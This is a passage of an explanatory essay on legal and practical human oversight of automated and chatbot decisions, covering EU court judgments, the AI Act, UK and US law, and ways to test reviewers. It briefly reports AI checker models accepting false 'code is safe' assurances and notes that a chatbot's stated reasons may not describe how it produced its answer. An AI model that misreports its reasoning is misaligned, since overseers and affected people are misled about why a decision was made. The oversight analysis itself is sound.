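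Two companies can also divide the work so that neither seems to have made an automated decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

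The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected this division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, which the law prohibited unless an exception applied. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether one did.

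The judges' main worry was a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

Under this judgment, a score's legal status depends on how others use it. That is sensible, but the judges did not specify how often a bank must depart from a score before the score stops playing a determining role. A bank could overrule one score in twenty at random and look more independent without reviewing anything.

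### Explaining a refused phone contract

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the decision was based on. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

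According to the court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not have been enough, because few people could make sense of it. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency wants to protect a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any mismatch between the result it reported to her and the one it had actually produced.

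The "actually applied" standard is hard to meet with a chatbot. If the student asked the college for an explanation, the clerk could ask the chatbot why it had recommended refusal, but its fluent reasons would be a new output and might not describe how it had produced the first one. The clerk would do better to run the application again several times with one fact changed, such as the family's income, and see whether the answer changed. That would give the student something to dispute. Reading the application would still be much better, because the clerk could see that it mentions no second house.

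Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed weakening it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but an early draft by the member states left out that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

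### What the law says a reviewer must have

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts.

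The Act also lets organisations automate a wider range of significant decisions than before, except where the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so a college has an incentive to describe its bursar's signature as meaningful.

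The EU's AI Act regulates reviewers of "high-risk" AI systems more directly. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit and access to essential services. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, although being aware of a bias does not necessarily remove it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

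Neither article mentions time for review. A court could reasonably read "necessary support" to include it, but a college that trained its bursar thoroughly and then sent the bursar forty memos to review in an afternoon could at least argue that it had complied.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because someone who takes longer than that to appeal could find the log gone. Lawyers in the Robodebt case were still finding important documents years after the scheme had ended.

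For face recognition and similar systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Governments can exempt the police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. Article 26 still bars the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because software matched their face in recorded images.

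None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

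### Reasons in American law

When American courts review an agency's decision, they look more at the agency's reasons than at which officials read which documents. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found led to its choice. Judges consider the reasons the agency gave at the time and ignore better ones that its lawyers think of later. In 2019 the Court blocked a planned census question on citizenship because the official reason for it appeared contrived.

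A chatbot's paragraph can easily fail this test, because if nobody examined the data, the agency has no facts of its own to connect to its choice. The judge who put the American health department's new grant terms on hold used this kind of reasoning when he found them likely arbitrary.

It is much harder to prove that an official signed something unread. The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", although subordinates may sift the evidence first. Five years later, in the same dispute, it held that courts should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. Courts make exceptions when there are strong signs of bad faith. An official who signs a memo without reading anything will therefore usually get away with it if the memo gives plausible reasons and the file reasonably supports them.

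The White House budget office gave agencies more specific instructions in memorandum M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, the week officials were cancelling the humanities grants. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

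The memorandum is better designed than Article 22 on this point, because an agency can't avoid the duties by adding a person who signs. But it relies on agencies to police themselves, and someone who loses a benefit generally can't sue over a breach of a White House memorandum.

### Green's objection to oversight

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks most rules of this kind are a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and made two criticisms of them.

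The first criticism is that people can't do what the policies ask because they can't reliably tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Explanations and training have not fixed this. The second criticism would hold even if many reviewers did fairly well. Governments use the promise of oversight to justify adopting flawed or controversial systems, so a human check does harm when it leads them to accept a tool they should have rejected. When a system fails, people blame the reviewer instead of those who chose it.

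Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public, or a body that answers to it, would then review the evidence and reasoning and could refuse permission.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government agencies, has adopted something similar for its own staff. Its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), requires managers to assess and approve each use of AI in advance and review it three to twelve months after it starts. Among ways to reduce a risk, the policy ranks changes to the process first and instructions to staff last, because the aim is to prevent problems rather than leave them to individuals. Staff may not use AI to make or recommend discretionary decisions.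 They may use it to summarise documents, but the decision-maker must personally consider the arguments people have made. The main difference from Green's proposal is that senior officials, not the public, give approval.

Much of the evidence on why people don't check supports Green's first criticism, but an important exception comes from real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and reported in 2020 that staff had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had information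 that didn't depend on the score.

This suggests that Green is right about reviewers who have only the output, but too pessimistic about those who also have good evidence of their own. His proposal still holds, because he asks for proof that oversight works, and an agency like Allegheny's might be able to provide some.

An agency that had tested a tool before approving it and found it wrong in 3 per cent of cases would still need somebody to catch those errors. Prior approval also does not stop an official from opening a free chatbot in a browser without telling anyone, unless the organisation blocks or forbids unapproved tools, as the Ombudsman does.

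### Measures that improve checking

One well-tested measure is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research showing that this makes people rely less on wrong advice. In a well-known 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an office that surveyed its staff might drop the measure because it was unpopular.

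Answering before seeing the AI's output has other drawbacks. The West Point cadets, who also answered first, often stuck to a wrong answer despite good advice. A clerk who assesses an application properly before opening the chatbot has also already done the work that the chatbot was supposed to save. A college might sensibly require this initial assessment for a random sample of applications and for every proposed refusal.

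Helming and Marsh describe a less demanding version for policy work. In their fictional example, an official lists the people affected and the main trade-offs before consulting a chatbot, and marks anything she adds afterwards. Her manager can then see where the chatbot changed her mind and ask why.

A second measure is to plant errors among the real cases, as airports do by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of ordinary bags. This is meant to counter people's tendency to overlook things they rarely find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

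Planted errors also help estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors, and the staff find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If the staff are equally good at finding both kinds, they catch about 60 per cent, so there were probably about 50 real errors, of which 20 are still in the files. With so few planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 83. The estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones. The workers who checked emissions figures were much better at spotting garbled numbers than mistakes about the reporting rules, so a manager who planted only garbled numbers would greatly overestimate the share of real errors they catch. Someone must remove the planted errors before they affect an applicant.

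The third measure, a log of disagreements, has less experimental support but costs little. If tests show that a tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the log shows that reviewers reject only 1 per cent of its outputs, the reviewers are missing most of the errors. The log should also record the reason for each rejection and enough about the case to show whether staff overrule the tool only for applicants they like. Managers should not set a target for disagreement, because staff could meet it by rejecting outputs at random.

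### What it costs to review 1,160 descriptions

Suppose a chatbot has labelled 1,160 short project descriptions, roughly as many as Fox put through ChatGPT, and any project labelled "yes" will lose its grant. The chatbot finishes within the hour, probably for a few dollars. An agency can then have its staff spend one minute or twenty reviewing each label.

In one minute a reviewer can read the description and the chatbot's explanation and notice if they don't fit together. This would catch some absurd answers, such as a yes for a Dutch colonial house because it was Dutch. It won't reveal that the description left out something important, or that the chatbot invented a plausible detail in its explanation. In twenty minutes the reviewer can open the application, read the relevant parts and write down a reason for the decision.

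Suppose that 15 per cent of the labels, or 174, are wrong, and that a third of those errors are visible from the description alone. A reviewer who spends one minute on each label catches 70 per cent of the visible errors and none of the others. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each catches 80 per cent of all the errors. Staff time costs $50 an hour. These figures are invented, apart from the number of descriptions and the two review speeds.

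| | One minute each | Twenty minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 19 | 387 |
| Cost of staff time | $967 | $19,333 |
| Wrong labels caught | 41 | 139 |
| Wrong labels missed | 133 | 35 |

The quick review takes one person about two and a half days, and the slow one takes about ten weeks. The slow review catches 98 more errors, each of which takes an average of just under four extra hours to catch, at a cost of about $190. The grants that the humanities agency cancelled were worth about $70,000 on average, so the slow review would be well worth the money to an agency that cared about getting the answers right.

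More review time does not fix a poorly defined question. If nobody has defined the category, ten reviewers with twenty minutes each will apply their own definitions, and their corrections may be no more consistent than the chatbot's labels.

The agency could save time by starting with a random sample. Reviewing 100 descriptions for twenty minutes each would take about 33 hours and, on these assumptions, turn up about 12 errors, enough to show that the tool isn't fit for the job. This is a strong practical argument for Green's sequence of testing a tool before using it. But a sample can't justify the decision about any project outside it. Each grantee is entitled to a reason that fits their own project, and somebody has to look at the project to give one.

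A second batch of 1,160 labels costs another few dollars, but being accountable for it takes another 387 hours of review. *AI and the Accountability Lag* suggests asking what would happen if an organisation used its system a hundred times as much. Here, the review would take nearly 39,000 hours, or more than twenty people working full time for a year. An organisation that has not hired those people will either make fewer decisions or spend less time on each, and its written policy on human review may not change.

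AI may lower the cost of review. A second model could check every label overnight against independent evidence, the full application, and show the reviewer the passages that conflict. Liu and Gao's experiments are a reason for some caution. They gave language models computer code to inspect for security flaws, along with notes from another tool, some of them false. The models tended to dispute false alarms but accept false assurances that the code was safe, and the false assurances lowered their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Having a model verify each claim separately raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and could have been chance. An agency should therefore test an AI checker with planted errors, as it would test its staff. Even with a very good checker, a person would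 still have to read the conflicting passages, decide, and explain the decision to the grantee.

Skipping the careful review also shifts some of the work to the people harmed by the errors. If grantees spend ten hours on an appeal for each of the 133 projects wrongly labelled after the quick review, the appeals will take them 1,330 hours, more than three times as long as the careful review would have taken. The agency's accounts will show a saving of $18,366, because the agency doesn't have to record the grantees' time.
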